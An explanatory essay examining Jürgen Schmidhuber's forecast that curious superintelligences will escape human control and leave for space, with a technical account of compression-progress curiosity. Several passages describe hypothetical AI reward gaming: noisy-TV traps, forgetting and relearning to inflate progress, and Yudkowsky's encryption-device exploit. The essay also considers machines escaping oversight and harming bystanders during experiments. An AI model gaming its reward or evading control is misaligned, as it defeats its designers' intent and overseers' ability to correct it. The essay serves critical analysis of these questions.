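# Would Curious Superintelligences Ignore Humans and Leave for Space? Jürgen Schmidhuber's Claim Examined

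## What does Schmidhuber say superintelligent machines will do?

Jürgen Schmidhuber is a German computer scientist who has worked since the 1980s on artificial neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn by changing the strength of their connections. He is scientific director of the Swiss AI lab IDSIA and holds a post at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia. In 1997 he and his former student Sepp Hochreiter published Long Short-Term Memory, a network that can carry information across long sequences such as speech. Technology companies later used it widely. According to the speaker biography for ICLR's *Invited Talk # 1* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference, his lab's networks improved speech recognition on over two billion Android phones. His main goal since the age of 15, according to the same biography, has been to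 build a self-improving AI smarter than himself and then retire.

Since at least 2015, Schmidhuber has argued that AIs far smarter than people will be curious, will find humans of little lasting interest, and will largely leave humanity alone. He expects them to go into space, where most matter and energy is. He also expects them to escape human control. Many people who share that expectation regard it as a catastrophe, but he is cheerful about it.

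A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, so a program that only plays chess does not qualify. Schmidhuber (2024) made the same distinction in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*. He said that machines have beaten the best humans at chess since 1997 and at recognising traffic signs since 2011, and that the open question is when one machine will do so in "basically everything".

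Curiosity has a technical meaning in Schmidhuber's work, based on compression. To compress data is to describe it in fewer bits by finding regularities in it. Suppose a camera watches a lamp that switches on or off every second for 1,000 seconds. A plain record, at one bit per second, takes 1,000 bits. A learner that notices the alternation can replace the record with a short rule, which might take 40 bits, and so save 960. Compression progress is the number of bits a learner saves by improving its model of data it has already seen, here 960. If the learner looks at the same record again, it saves nothing, because it already has the rule. It also saves nothing on pure static, which has no rule to find. In 2024, Schmidhuber gave the example of a network that has seen many faces. It stores a typical face and needs to record only how each new face differs from it.

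He proposes giving the machine an intrinsic reward for this progress, one that it generates for itself and that does not depend on any outside task. This reward leads the machine to look for experiences that it does not yet understand but can learn to. In *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the Boston Consulting Group, he listed his understanding of curiosity and how to implement it among the things he is proud of.

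### The answer on Reddit

On March 4, 2015, Schmidhuber began answering readers' questions on Reddit, and he continued for several days. FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA* ("ask me anything") is a selection of his replies. One reader asked what he thought of the threat that artificial superintelligence poses to mankind. His reply, half a dozen short paragraphs long, remains the fullest brief statement of his position.

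Schmidhuber began by guessing that there is "no lasting way" of controlling systems that are much smarter than humans, pursue their own goals, and are curious and creative as mammals are, but on a much grander scale. Discussions of AI risk often focus on how people might keep control. Schmidhuber instead hoped that there would not be too many conflicts between the goals of humans and those of the machines.

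He based the hope on the claim that humans and other animals care about those they can compete and collaborate with. Politicians are interested in other politicians, scientists in other scientists, children in children of the same age, and goats in other goats. By the same rule, he argued, superintelligent AIs will care mostly about other superintelligent AIs. Humans would be to them roughly what ants are to humans. To make the comparison less alarming, he added that people are much smarter than ants but don't exterminate them, "except for the few that invade our homes", and that all the ants in the world still weigh about as much as all the people.

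People kill ants that are in the way, so the comparison reassures only if humans are mostly not in the way of superintelligent machines. Schmidhuber argued that they mostly aren't. He wrote that human interests hardly extend beyond a "very thin film of biosphere" around one planet, full of oxygen that makes many robots rust. The rest of the solar system is hostile to people but well suited to the right kind of robot. Some of the most important explorers of the twentieth century were already robotic spacecraft, even though they weren't very intelligent.

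Then he told his readers to "go crazy" and imagine an advanced robot civilisation in the asteroid belt, the band of rocky bodies between Mars and Jupiter. The belt holds material for innumerable self-replicating robot factories. Energy would be plentiful too, since, as he noted, Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light (about one part in 2.2 billion, based on Earth's size and distance from the sun). Robot minds would travel by radio across the solar system and beyond. He asked, "Why should advanced robots care much for our puny territory", and signed off as an optimist, with a smiley.

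Another reader asked Schmidhuber whether he still believed an older, more pessimistic remark of his, that attempts to ensure there are only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed" because many users will give their machines many different goals, some of them in conflict with human goals. Schmidhuber neither repeated nor withdrew the remark. He guessed that the biggest threat to humans will, as always, come from other humans, mostly because humans share similar goals, which leads to conflict. Otherwise, he referred the reader to his optimistic answer.

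### What he has kept and what he has changed

Schmidhuber has since presented this picture at a technology conference and a United Nations summit, in newspapers and magazines, and in a Spanish bank's lecture series. Its core has hardly changed. AIs set their own goals and go into space, where most resources are, and humans cannot follow. He even repeats the same details, such as the thin film of biosphere, the billionth of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, and the factories in the asteroid belt.

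Schmidhuber's timetable has changed a good deal. At the WIRED2016 conference he predicted trillions of self-replicating factories in the asteroid belt by 2050 and the colonisation of the galaxy a few million years later. Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* mistakenly gave the first date for the second event in its headline. On April 18, 2017 the Guardian published an interview with a headline, preserved in 2Luxury2's *Jürgen Schmidhuber on the robot future* (2017), in which he says robots will pay as much attention to people as people do to ants. In the interview, as quoted by Axios, he says the machines will see little point in staying in the biosphere, "march out to where the resources are" and colonise the Milky Way in "a couple of million years".

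Seven weeks later, in his keynote to the UN's AI for Good summit, Schmidhuber shortened his estimate, saying that AIs would fill the galaxy within "a few hundred thousand years", starting this century (TelecomTV, *Moonshot*, 2017). The far edge of the galaxy is some 75,000 light-years away, so his earlier estimate of a couple of million years requires an average speed of around 4 percent of the speed of light, while 300,000 years requires 25 percent. AIs could travel by radio at the speed of light, but only after something slower had carried receivers to the destination. He repeated the shorter estimate in *AI and the (Really) Big Picture* (2023), an interview feature in the magazine Luckbox, and gave tens of billions of years for the rest of the reachable universe.

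Schmidhuber's predicted date for the machines' arrival has also shifted, mostly closer. In the Guardian interview he expected AI to surpass human intelligence by 2050. In 2023 he expected cheap AIs with the computing power of a human brain by about 2030, and a turning point around 2040 that he calls Omega, his name for the singularity. He gets the date from a numerical pattern. Dividing the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang by four gives about 3.5 billion years, the age of life on Earth. Dividing by four again gives the date of animal-like life, about 900 million years ago, and a third division gives that of the first mammals. The series continues through primates, stone tools and fire, until the fifteenth division brings the interval down to about 13 years. This is weak evidence, because history offers so many candidate milestones that a person free to choose among them can find one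 near most dates. The rest of his argument doesn't depend on Omega, since it concerns what superintelligence would do rather than when it will arrive.

Schmidhuber's explanation of why the machines will leave has also changed, though less visibly. In 2015 he said space offered robots "incredible new opportunities", while they had no reason to care about Earth. In 2016, by Futurism's account, he said they would be scientists exploring the galaxy out of curiosity. By 2023 he described leaving as a necessity. In *AI and the (Really) Big Picture* he said that building larger AIs in larger numbers takes matter and energy found mainly in space, so most AIs must move there. "Those who don't won't have an impact", he added. In 2024 he again said that the artificial scientists will leave to build more AIs, robots and factories.

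This argument differs from the one about curiosity and is in one respect stronger, because it does not require most superintelligences to want to leave. If some leave and multiply, then after enough time nearly all machines will be their descendants, whatever the others preferred. Biologists explain in the same way why living things are good at reproducing. But the argument gains this strength by relying on growth instead of curiosity, and an AI that wants to grow may view Earth quite differently from one that finds it dull.

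His confidence has also grown. In the Reddit answer he hedged with "I guess" and "we may hope". Asked in the same session about the next twenty years, he said he had "no idea what is going to happen", and compared a human who predicts the future of humankind to a neuron that predicts what its brain will do. At the UN summit two years later he called it "clear" that AIs would transcend humans. In 2024, after describing their spread through the visible universe, he added: "that's what's going to happen." In that talk he pointed to the price of computing, which falls by a factor of ten every five years. If that trend holds, it is a reason to expect powerful machines soon, but it isn't evidence about what they will want.

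His reassurances have not become firmer in the same way. When the BCG interviewer asked about danger, he said he did not think people should be afraid and repeated the ant comparison. At the 2024 masterclass, an audience member asked if he could reassure people who fear that AI will become self-aware and escape control. Schmidhuber answered that he did not have "exactly a reassuring message" but saw little reason to worry. He then explained at length how a machine can come to represent itself, but he did not return to the question of control or mention ants anywhere in the talk.

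In 2026 he was still lecturing on the same themes. The programme for a January event in IAI's *Jürgen Schmidhuber on AI, Intelligence, and the Future of Scientific Discovery* covers only the underlying theory, that intelligence is learning to predict and compress the world, and does not mention asteroids. Media Marketing's *While the world is discovering ChatGPT* describes his lecture at that year's Dani komunikacija festival as moving rapidly back and forth between the Big Bang, neural networks, self-replicating machines and the fate of the universe.

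### The argument in five premises

Schmidhuber makes his case in conversation, and he has not numbered its steps. Put in order, they are these:

1. Advanced AIs will be curious and will set their own goals.
2. They will lose interest in what they have understood, humans included, and will turn to one another.
3. Most matter and energy lies off Earth, in places where machines fare better than humans.
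4. So the AIs will go there.
5. Conflict arises between those who share goals. Humans and superintelligences share few, so the superintelligences will leave humans largely alone.

He defends premise 1 in two ways. First, he says such machines already exist on a small scale. In 2024 he said that his lab has for decades had AIs that invent their own experiments, much as babies do. Second, he claims that an AI without the freedom to set its own goals will not become as smart as AIs that have it. If that is right, the most capable machines will be free ones, even if most companies would rather sell obedient tools. He does not demonstrate that this freedom makes AIs smarter, and a critic could fairly ask why a machine pursuing goals its owners chose should be any less capable. Still, the premise requires only the most capable AIs to be curious, not all of them.

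Schmidhuber supports premise 2 in two separate ways and moves between them without comment. The first is the theory of compression progress, which holds that a learner gains nothing from data it can already compress fully, so a human being, once understood, is like the blinking lamp. The second is the Reddit rule that creatures attend to those they can compete or collaborate with. The two can give different answers. Entomologists spend their careers on ants without competing or collaborating with them. The Reddit rule implies that there should be no entomologists, whereas the theory of compression progress implies that there will be some for as long as there is more to learn about ants.

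Schmidhuber allows that some machines may study humans, as entomologists study insects. In 2017 he gave an interview in Berlin, which The Hindu published that year as *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*. That headline sounds like the reverse of the Guardian's eight months earlier. At the 2024 masterclass, he expected AI scientists to be "super interested" in how a biological civilisation gave rise to them, with specialist AI historians studying the fine detail. He reconciles this with premise 2 by supposing that the fascination fades as understanding grows.

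Premise 3 is his best supported, at least for matter and energy. Nearly all the sun's light misses Earth, and nearly all the matter in the solar system is elsewhere.

Premise 4 does not follow from premise 3 alone. Plenty of gold is dissolved in the sea, for example, but nobody goes to get it. Premise 4 follows only if the AIs also want a great deal of matter and energy, which is why the shift from curiosity to growth is important. Going to space also doesn't mean abandoning Earth. In the 2024 talk, the AIs "spread" from the biosphere through the solar system, so they may well remain on Earth too. Schmidhuber's remark that "most" AIs will have to go where the resources are also implies that some will not.

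In premise 5, Schmidhuber thinks the dangerous beings are those who share our goals, although people tend to fear those whose goals are alien to theirs. Human history offers many examples of conflict over shared goals, such as farmers quarrelling over a well. But under premise 4, the AIs want large amounts of matter and energy, which humans also need, so the two sides do share a goal. Premise 5 therefore holds only if the AIs can get these resources elsewhere and find it easier or more attractive to do so, which makes the harmlessness of superintelligence depend on the economics of mining asteroids.

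### Forecast, comfort and value

Schmidhuber's talks combine three claims, and a reader can accept any one of them without the others. The first is a forecast that curious machines will surpass people, set their own course and spread through space. It rests on premises 1 to 4. The second is that humans will come to little harm in the process, which also requires premise 5. A reader could believe the forecast but expect the machines to use up Earth as they leave, or doubt that AIs will ever leave but think people quite safe among them.

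The third is a value judgement. "We are not going to stay the crown of creation, that's clear", he told the UN summit, and added that people can still feel beauty in being part of a grander process, which he compared with the origin of life 3.5 billion years ago. He was predicting that humans will lose their place at the top, but also expressing an attitude to the loss, and no observation of machines could confirm or refute that attitude. He had put it more bluntly at WIRED2016, where he said humans would not play a big role in the galaxy, "but that's ok".

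In 2023 Schmidhuber suggested that "human-dominated history" may end, which is different from humans dying out. In 2024 he pictured people carrying on much as before beside smarter beings who "do their own thing". People would keep inventing what he calls luxury jobs, which nobody needs for survival and which mostly consist of dealing with other people. It would therefore be unfair to read his predictions as welcoming human extinction.

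For the years before superintelligent machines leave for space, Schmidhuber makes a separate, commercial argument. Companies want to sell AI and customers buy what they think is good for them, so, he says, there is a strong commercial bias towards helpful machines. He estimates that 95 percent of AI research aims to make human lives easier and 5 percent to improve weapons. He sees no way to stop the AI arms race, though hydrogen bombs still worry him more. The commercial argument applies while machines serve customers, and his argument that AIs will not care what happens to humans applies once they have somewhere better to go. Neither argument covers a possible period in between, when AIs already pursue their own goals but still depend on Earth's mines, power stations and chip factories.

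## How does compression progress work as a drive, and do today's AI systems have it?

Premise 1 holds that advanced AIs will be curious and will set their own goals. Schmidhuber has a specific design for a curious machine in mind, which he has worked on since 1990 and described precisely enough for others to build and test. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) explains the design in words and gives the mathematics in an appendix. He restated it in 2010 in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*.

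### The design

The machine starts by storing everything it senses, everything it does and every reward it receives. Schmidhuber thinks this is more practical than it sounds. He estimates that half the storage capacity of a human brain could hold a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second, roughly the data rate of a film of reasonable quality.

A second part, the compressor, looks for regularities in the record. It is usually a neural network that learns to predict some of the data from the rest. A machine with a good predictor can compress the data by storing only the predictor and its errors. Schmidhuber's favourite example is Newton's law of gravity, which is only a few symbols long but greatly shortens descriptions of falling apples.

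Each improvement earns an intrinsic reward, the number of bits it saves on the record.

The reward goes to the last part, the controller, which chooses the machine's actions, such as where to point the camera, which door to open or which experiment to run. It is trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program comes to favour actions that have led to reward. Because the controller is rewarded only when the compressor improves, it learns to seek out the data from which the compressor can learn most.

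In symbols, the reward is

r_int(t+1) = f(C_old, C_new)

where the old cost is C_old = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) and the new cost is C_new = C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1)).

Here t counts time steps, and h(≤t+1) is the history up to and including step t+1. The compressor at step t is p(t), and p(t+1) is the compressor after one more step of learning. C(p, h) is the number of bits needed to describe the history h with the compressor p, including the length of the compressor itself and the corrections for whatever it predicts wrongly. The function f turns the bit counts for p(t) and p(t+1) into a reward, and Schmidhuber's obvious choice for it is subtraction, f(a, b) = a − b. The reward r_int is then the number of bits saved.

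Schmidhuber insists on measuring the old and new compressors on the same record. The record grows at every step, so its description usually gets longer even while the compressor improves. Comparing yesterday's compressor on yesterday's record with today's on today's would make a longer record look like a worse compressor.

He also gives a version of C that adds the logarithm of the compressor's running time. In that version, a compressor that does the same job in half the time saves one bit. A machine can therefore earn reward by finding a faster explanation as well as a shorter one.

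The controller's full reward at each step is r(t) = g(r_ext(t), r_int(t)). The term r_ext is external reward, the kind that comes from outside the machine, such as a penalty for bumping into a wall or a bonus for finishing a job. The function g combines the two, most simply by adding them. The controller tries to maximise

u(t) = E_μ( r(t+1) + r(t+2) + … + r(T) | h(≤t) )

This is the total reward the machine can expect from the next step until its life ends at step T, given its history so far. E_μ is the average over the ways the world might respond, weighted by their true probabilities μ, which the machine does not know. Schmidhuber notes that the sum accounts for the machine's remaining lifespan, so a machine could raise its total by living longer. For a purely curious machine, r_ext is zero at every step, so only the bits count toward its total.

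### Three streams of a million bits

Suppose such a machine has recorded three streams of data, each a million bits long. The first is pure noise, such as the results of a million coin tosses. The second follows a pattern that the compressor already has. The third contains a regularity that the compressor has not yet found, so it looks almost like noise and takes 900,000 bits to describe. After some study, the compressor finds the regularity and shortens the description to 300,000 bits.

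| Stream | Bits before study | Bits after study | Reward | Reward for studying it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Known pattern | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Learnable pattern | 900,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 0 |

Noise and the known pattern give no reward, for the same reasons as the static and the blinking lamp. The learnable pattern gives a reward of 600,000 bits, but only once. If another million bits of the same kind arrive, the compressor immediately describes them in 300,000 bits, and the reward is zero because it has learned nothing new. The remaining 300,000 bits might contain a second regularity, which would bring more reward when the compressor found it. But the total reward from the stream can never exceed 900,000 bits minus the length of its shortest possible description.

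Boredom therefore needs no separate mechanism. The machine can learn only so much from a finite body of data, and once it has learned all of it, the data are as worthless to it as noise. Schmidhuber likewise calls a thing beautiful to an observer who can describe it briefly, but interesting only while that description is getting shorter. A song that someone has just heard ten times in a row may be as beautiful as ever but too predictable to be interesting, and a song in a wholly unfamiliar style may not be interesting yet.

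Machines also differ in what bores them. The digits of pi look random to a program that looks only for statistical regularities, since each digit appears about as often as any other. A weak compressor would get no reward from them and move on. A stronger one could find the very short program that computes them all, and would get a reward nearly equal to their full length. Schmidhuber adds that the controller will lose interest in things that would take more effort to learn than the alternatives, so a machine may ignore something it could understand.

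The controller can seek out data it has not yet seen by learning where it has made progress before. Schmidhuber's 2010 paper gives the example of a room full of red and blue boxes. Each red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box contains noise. The controller cannot know what the next red box holds, but it can learn that red boxes have brought reward and blue ones haven't, and so open another red one.

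### The noisy television

In Schmidhuber's first version of the drive, from 1990, the controller earned reward whenever the machine's model of the world made a wrong prediction. An error seems a good sign that there is something left to learn. As the model improved, the errors would shrink, the reward would run out and the controller would move on. He published the idea in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991).

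But some errors never shrink. If we reward the controller for surprise, measured in bits, on the same three streams, noise earns it a million bits every time, because every coin toss is one bit of surprise. The learnable pattern earns 900,000 at first and 300,000 afterwards, and the known pattern earns almost nothing. The controller will therefore watch coin tosses forever. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the image of a robot stuck in front of a television that shows static. Rewarding predictability instead has the opposite problem, since the machine would do best in a dark room where nothing happens. Schmidhuber uses the dark room and the screen of static as his two examples of boring data, and a reward for progress gives the machine no reason to stay with either.

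Schmidhuber described the flaw in his second paper that year, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), where he noted that in an unpredictable environment the controller would earn reward "although it cannot be expected that the world model will improve". To fix this, he added a network that estimated how reliable the model's predictions were in each situation. The controller received a positive reward when that reliability rose and a negative one when it fell. In the same paper he defined curiosity as the desire to improve a predictor of the environment's reactions. Compression progress is the same idea, with improvement measured in bits.

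In the experiment, an agent moved around a two-dimensional world with 100 states, some of which reacted to it in regular ways and others at random. The curious agent soon concentrated on the states where its model could still improve, and the model's error on the regular reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. This showed that the mechanism worked, though only in a tiny world and against a weak baseline. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), which is not Schmidhuber's own work, traces both the noisy-TV problem and the first proposed solution to his 1991 research.

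The simpler reward, for prediction error, nevertheless became popular, partly because it is easy to compute. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested it in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. Their agents never saw the game's score during training and earned reward only when they failed to predict the consequences of their own actions. Even so, they outscored an agent pressing buttons at random in 70 or 75 percent of the Atari games, depending on which of two methods they used to summarise the screen.

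The researchers suggested that this may have as much to do with games as with curiosity. Game designers are good at showing new things to players who make progress. In Breakout, for instance, the curious agent knocks out bricks because doing so leaves ever more complicated arrangements of them. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random ones. The agents also tended to avoid dying, although death carried no penalty, because it sent them back to the start of the game, which they had already seen many times.

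Burda and colleagues then put a television in a virtual maze and let the agent control it. The agent could now produce surprises without going anywhere, and it learned the maze far more slowly. They concluded that an agent that can itself cause randomness "can reward itself without making any actual progress".

### Measuring progress in practice

Rewarding learning progress solves the noisy-TV problem in theory, but how much a model has improved is harder to measure than how wrong it is. Schmidhuber saw this difficulty early. The computation needed to score a compressor on the whole record grows in proportion to the record, so a machine that kept checking everything it had ever seen would soon do little else. He wrote in 2010 that every practical version so far had looked at only parts of the history. The reward also arrives only after the compressor has finished training, so the controller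 has to work out which of its earlier actions earned it.

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) still called robust exploration in the presence of noise an open problem. Inspired by Alexandr Ten and colleagues' finding that people track their own learning progress as they explore, they built a method that does the same, called Learning Progress Monitoring. One network predicts what the agent will see next, and a second predicts how wrong the previous version of the first network would have been. The reward is the predicted old error minus the actual new error.

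Keeping the old model and running it again would be simpler than adding a second network. But Hou and colleagues proved that a comparison with a single old model can come out negative even when the agent has learned something, because that model may have been accurate by chance. Using the expected old error removes this problem if the noise in the observations has a simple bell-shaped distribution. They say it is hard to tell how far the proof holds without that assumption, and rely on experiments instead.

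In the simplest experiment, one image was always followed by itself and another was followed by a random handwritten digit. The new method's reward fell to zero for both after about 150 training steps. A rival method designed to resist noise took about 400 steps and gave a higher reward for the random digits until then, while a third method never stopped giving them a higher reward. In a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit, the new method reached an average of 1,348 across a plain version and two noisy ones, 95 more than the next best method. In the plain version alone, a rival did best with 1,276 places, narrowly beating the new method.

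The method is robust to noise, but it can explore less than its rivals when there is none. On a control task in which a car has to get up a hill, it covered 76.5 percent of the possible situations, while several rivals covered about 90 percent. When Hou and colleagues added a source of noise, the method's coverage fell by an eighth and the rivals' fell by between a third and six sevenths, which put the method ahead with 67 percent against 61 for the runner-up. They ran each method only five times, and results varied enough between runs that the six-point lead may be luck, but the size of the rivals' losses is more convincing.

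Boredom also appeared in Montezuma's Revenge, a hard Atari game that gives almost no points for ordinary exploration. The curiosity reward faded as the agent used up the rooms it knew, then jumped when the agent broke into a new area after about 20 million steps.

In their preprint *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) asked whether an agent can collect the reward for compression progress without learning. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people start to aim at it. They show that only some forms of compression progress have this problem.

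Suppose a model's error on a fixed test goes from 10 to 7, back up to 8, and then down to 5. If the agent's reward is the drop in error at each step, with a rise counted as negative, the rewards are 3, −1 and 3. They add up to 5, the improvement from start to finish, and the total will always equal that improvement, whatever happens in between. No model can get its error on noise below a certain floor, so the total reward from noise is limited. But if the designer ignores rises in error, the rewards are 3, 0 and 3, and an agent can collect unlimited reward by repeatedly forgetting and relearning the same fact.

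The choice of test matters even more. When Mittal and Gupta scored progress on data the agent had picked, the apparent progress was about 40 times the real progress on a "sealed audit", a fixed test that the agent could neither choose nor inspect. In one experiment, a model trained directly on a small reusable test appeared to improve while getting worse on fresh examples.

Schmidhuber's formula has some protection against these failures. Because it uses subtraction, it counts losses as well as gains. Scoring on the whole history catches forgetting, and including the compressor's own length in C makes memorising pointless. Practical systems may not have this protection, because they use approximations that look at only parts of the history. Even the full formula measures progress on a record produced by the machine's own actions, so the machine could become very good at describing a corner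 of the world that it chose for being easy. A sealed audit prevents this, but somebody else has to decide what goes into it, which conflicts somewhat with premise 1, that the machine chooses its own goals.

Even with the sealed audit, the gains were modest. Mittal and Gupta gave a program 32 families of grid puzzles to practise on, 8 of which were pure noise. When they rewarded it for audited progress, it later filled in 38.7 percent of the relevant cells correctly, compared with 33.8 percent when they rewarded it for surprise. The surprise-driven program had spent half its time on noise. But a program that picked families at random reached 37.6 percent, and one given advance information about which families were noise reached only 39.1 percent. The progress-driven program still spent 22 percent of its time on noise, close to the 25 percent expected from random choice.

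### Are language models curious?

None of these agents is anything like a superintelligence. The most capable AI systems of the 2020s are built on language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). At first sight they are close to Schmidhuber's design, because training them is compression, on a larger scale than he could have tried in 1991. The usual training score is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Apart from the choice of units, this is the number of bits needed to store that token with the model's help.

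The model lacks the controller. Schmidhuber wrote in 2008, of all methods that find patterns in data without a teacher, that such learning "just analyzes and encodes the data but does not choose it". Engineers collect the text and decide its order. The training procedure feeds in a page of gibberish the same way as a page of physics, and a page the model can already recite the same way as one it predicts badly. The model gets better at compressing, but it earns no reward for the improvement and has no part that could use such a reward to seek out better text.

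After this stage, developers usually train language models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for outside tasks such as solving a mathematics problem correctly. Some researchers have added a reward for curiosity. *CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration, 2025) gives the model a bonus for answers that are surprising given its own predictions. It also uses several critics, networks that estimate how much reward an answer will bring, and treats disagreement among their estimates as a sign of something the model has not yet explored. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a bonus for reasoning steps to which the model had assigned a low probability, because models tend to produce more uniform answers as training goes on.

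Both bonuses reward surprise. In terms of the three streams, they depend on the bits before study and ignore the bits after it, which is the reward that Schmidhuber abandoned in 1991. The old problem has returned, because a language model can produce its own static by writing nonsense, without needing a television. *CDE* therefore caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward, and *Consistent Paths* includes a penalty that stops a few very improbable tokens from dominating the score. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a model can inflate its novelty score with incoherent output, and finds it unclear what should count as novelty for a language model. It also describes INTUITOR, a method that instead rewards the model for being certain.

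Other researchers use curiosity to decide what a system should find out. *WorldLLM* (2025) seems closest to Schmidhuber's picture of an artificial scientist. It uses curiosity-driven exploration to repeatedly propose and check hypotheses about how an environment works. In *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026), curiosity has the more modest role of helping an agent complete a user's task in phone apps. When the agent is uncertain about an unfamiliar app, it looks up outside information and writes itself a reference card.

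Developers generally fix a language model's parameters before they release it, so the model does not change while people use it. In Schmidhuber's notation, p(t+1) is then identical to p(t), both compress the history equally well, and the reward is zero whatever the model does. An agent might make some progress if the notes it keeps during a task count as part of its compressor, but the released model itself mostly does not improve. The published methods described here do not reward a language model for learning to compress its own history into fewer bits. Companies do not publish everything about how they train their largest models, though, so some of them may be testing rewards closer to Schmidhuber's.

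Premise 1 is therefore false of existing AI, except for small experimental agents. But Schmidhuber offers it as a forecast, and his main argument is that curious machines will become smarter than others. The argument has some merit. He reports that in his lab's experiments between 1991 and 2002, intrinsic reward sped up the learning of outside tasks. In Montezuma's Revenge, the method of Hou and colleagues began scoring after 20 million steps, while an established rival method needed 50 million. Curiosity helps most where outside rewards are rare, as they are in much of scientific research.

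But the argument supports curiosity as a means to other goals. In the 2008 paper, Schmidhuber conceded that a sufficiently general learning machine would discover for itself how useful exploring is, without a built-in drive to explore. He wanted to build the drive in because it would save computing time, possibly a great deal of it. A machine that explores because exploring helps with its task will stop when further learning no longer helps, while one that values compression progress for its own sake will continue as long as there is anything left to learn. The forecast about space and humans concerns the second kind of machine, but the evidence so far gives developers a reason to build the first kind, with a cap on its curiosity.

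### What the formula leaves out

Suppose somebody builds the second kind anyway. Its intrinsic reward depends only on the history and the compressor. The formula has no term for people, their property, or the state in which an experiment leaves the world. If a machine could learn how dams fail either by simulating one or by blowing one up, and each method saved 600,000 bits, both would earn the same reward, but if the explosion saved one bit more, it would earn the higher reward.

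In the 2008 paper, Schmidhuber says twice that he is ignoring the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat". But in the proverb, curiosity harms the curious animal, and his concern in that passage is whether exploring might hinder the machine's other tasks. He doesn't discuss there what it might do to bystanders.

A builder could put a penalty for harming people in the external reward, r_ext, alongside the penalty for bumping into walls. A purely curious machine, with r_ext equal to zero, has no place for such a penalty. The penalty's effect would depend on its size. If the external and curiosity rewards are simply added, as in Schmidhuber's example, a penalty of 500,000 does not prevent an action that saves 600,000 bits. The builder would need a very large penalty, an outright prohibition, or a cap like the one in *CDE*, and any restraint would come from what the builder added rather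 than from curiosity.

The omission also works in people's favour, because the formula doesn't reward a machine for hurting people, ruling them or winning. A machine driven only by this reward would be strictly indifferent to people. They would affect its reward only as a source of data that may or may not still be worth studying, or through owning things it needs in order to learn. The formula also doesn't specify where the data must come from, so the controller earns the same reward for a bit saved on observations of a distant galaxy as for a bit saved on a puzzle it made up for itself.

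## Would an AI seeking compression progress study the universe or make its own puzzles?

Schmidhuber expects the drive for compression progress to produce both scientists who find laws like Newton's and artists, such as caricaturists who draw a recognizable face in a few strokes. He argued this on October 3, 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The New Atlantis (2009), which covered the talk live, reported his claim that one artist could draw President Obama in five lines.

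The magazine's writer was unconvinced by the theory as an account of people, arguing that they admire a Jackson Pollock painting itself, not the simple equations that may lie behind it. In the question period, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute behind the summit and a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, asked what a machine with compression progress as its goal would do.

### The encryption objection

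Yudkowsky answered that the machine would neglect science and art and build a device that encrypts a very regular stream of ones and zeros, then reveals the key. Encryption scrambles data with a key, a string of random bits. Without the key, nobody can in practice tell the result from coin tosses, but anyone with the key can unscramble it quickly.

Suppose the device starts with a billion ones, which take only a few dozen bits to describe. It picks a random 256-bit key, keeps it secret, and sends the machine the encrypted stream. The machine's compressor can find no regularity in the stream, so storing it takes a billion bits. Then the device reveals the key. The machine can now replace the record with the key, an instruction to decrypt and the number of ones. These take about 300 bits if it already has the decryption program, so it saves about 999,999,700 bits. A laptop can encrypt a billion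 bits in about a second, and the device can then pick a new key and start again.

Astronomy cannot give the machine more reward than the device does. A machine can never save more bits than it has recorded, and the device lets it save nearly all of them. Real observations always contain something incompressible, such as the random flicker of a camera sensor, so a billion bits from a telescope will yield less reward than a billion bits from the device, even if the machine compresses them as well as possible. If the machine can record only so many bits per second, every second it spends at the telescope reduces its total reward.

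Yudkowsky later used the exchange as an example in *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained problems in AI safety. An unforeseen maximum is an option that scores higher on a goal than anything the goal's designer had in mind, and that the designer would not want. On this analysis, Schmidhuber compared the options that occurred to him, found that science and art scored best, and concluded that his goal would lead to them. Yudkowsky suggests that people easily miss options like the encryption device because they look for plans they would like themselves. He told the story again in a 2016 talk at Stanford, where he mocked Schmidhuber a little for having found "the one true utility function". MIRI's *AI Alignment* gives an abridged transcript of the talk.

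Schmidhuber does not appear to have published a reply to the objection, though Yudkowsky put it to him in person. Soon afterwards, in 2009, Steve Rayhawk raised a similar objection with Moshe Looks, a Google researcher. In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks (2010) thanked both Rayhawk and Schmidhuber for helpful discussion but recorded no answer from Schmidhuber, so any defence has to come from the theory itself.

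### Does the cost of computing block the trick?

Rayhawk's version uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. Showing the machine the sequence and then the seed has the same effect as revealing an encryption key. According to Looks, whether this earns a reward depends on how the machine counts computing time.

If computing time is unlimited and carries no penalty, the machine doesn't need anyone to reveal the key. It can store the first few hundred bits of the encrypted stream and a program that tries every possible key until one reproduces them. Together these are already a short description of the whole stream, so revealing the key would not compress it further.

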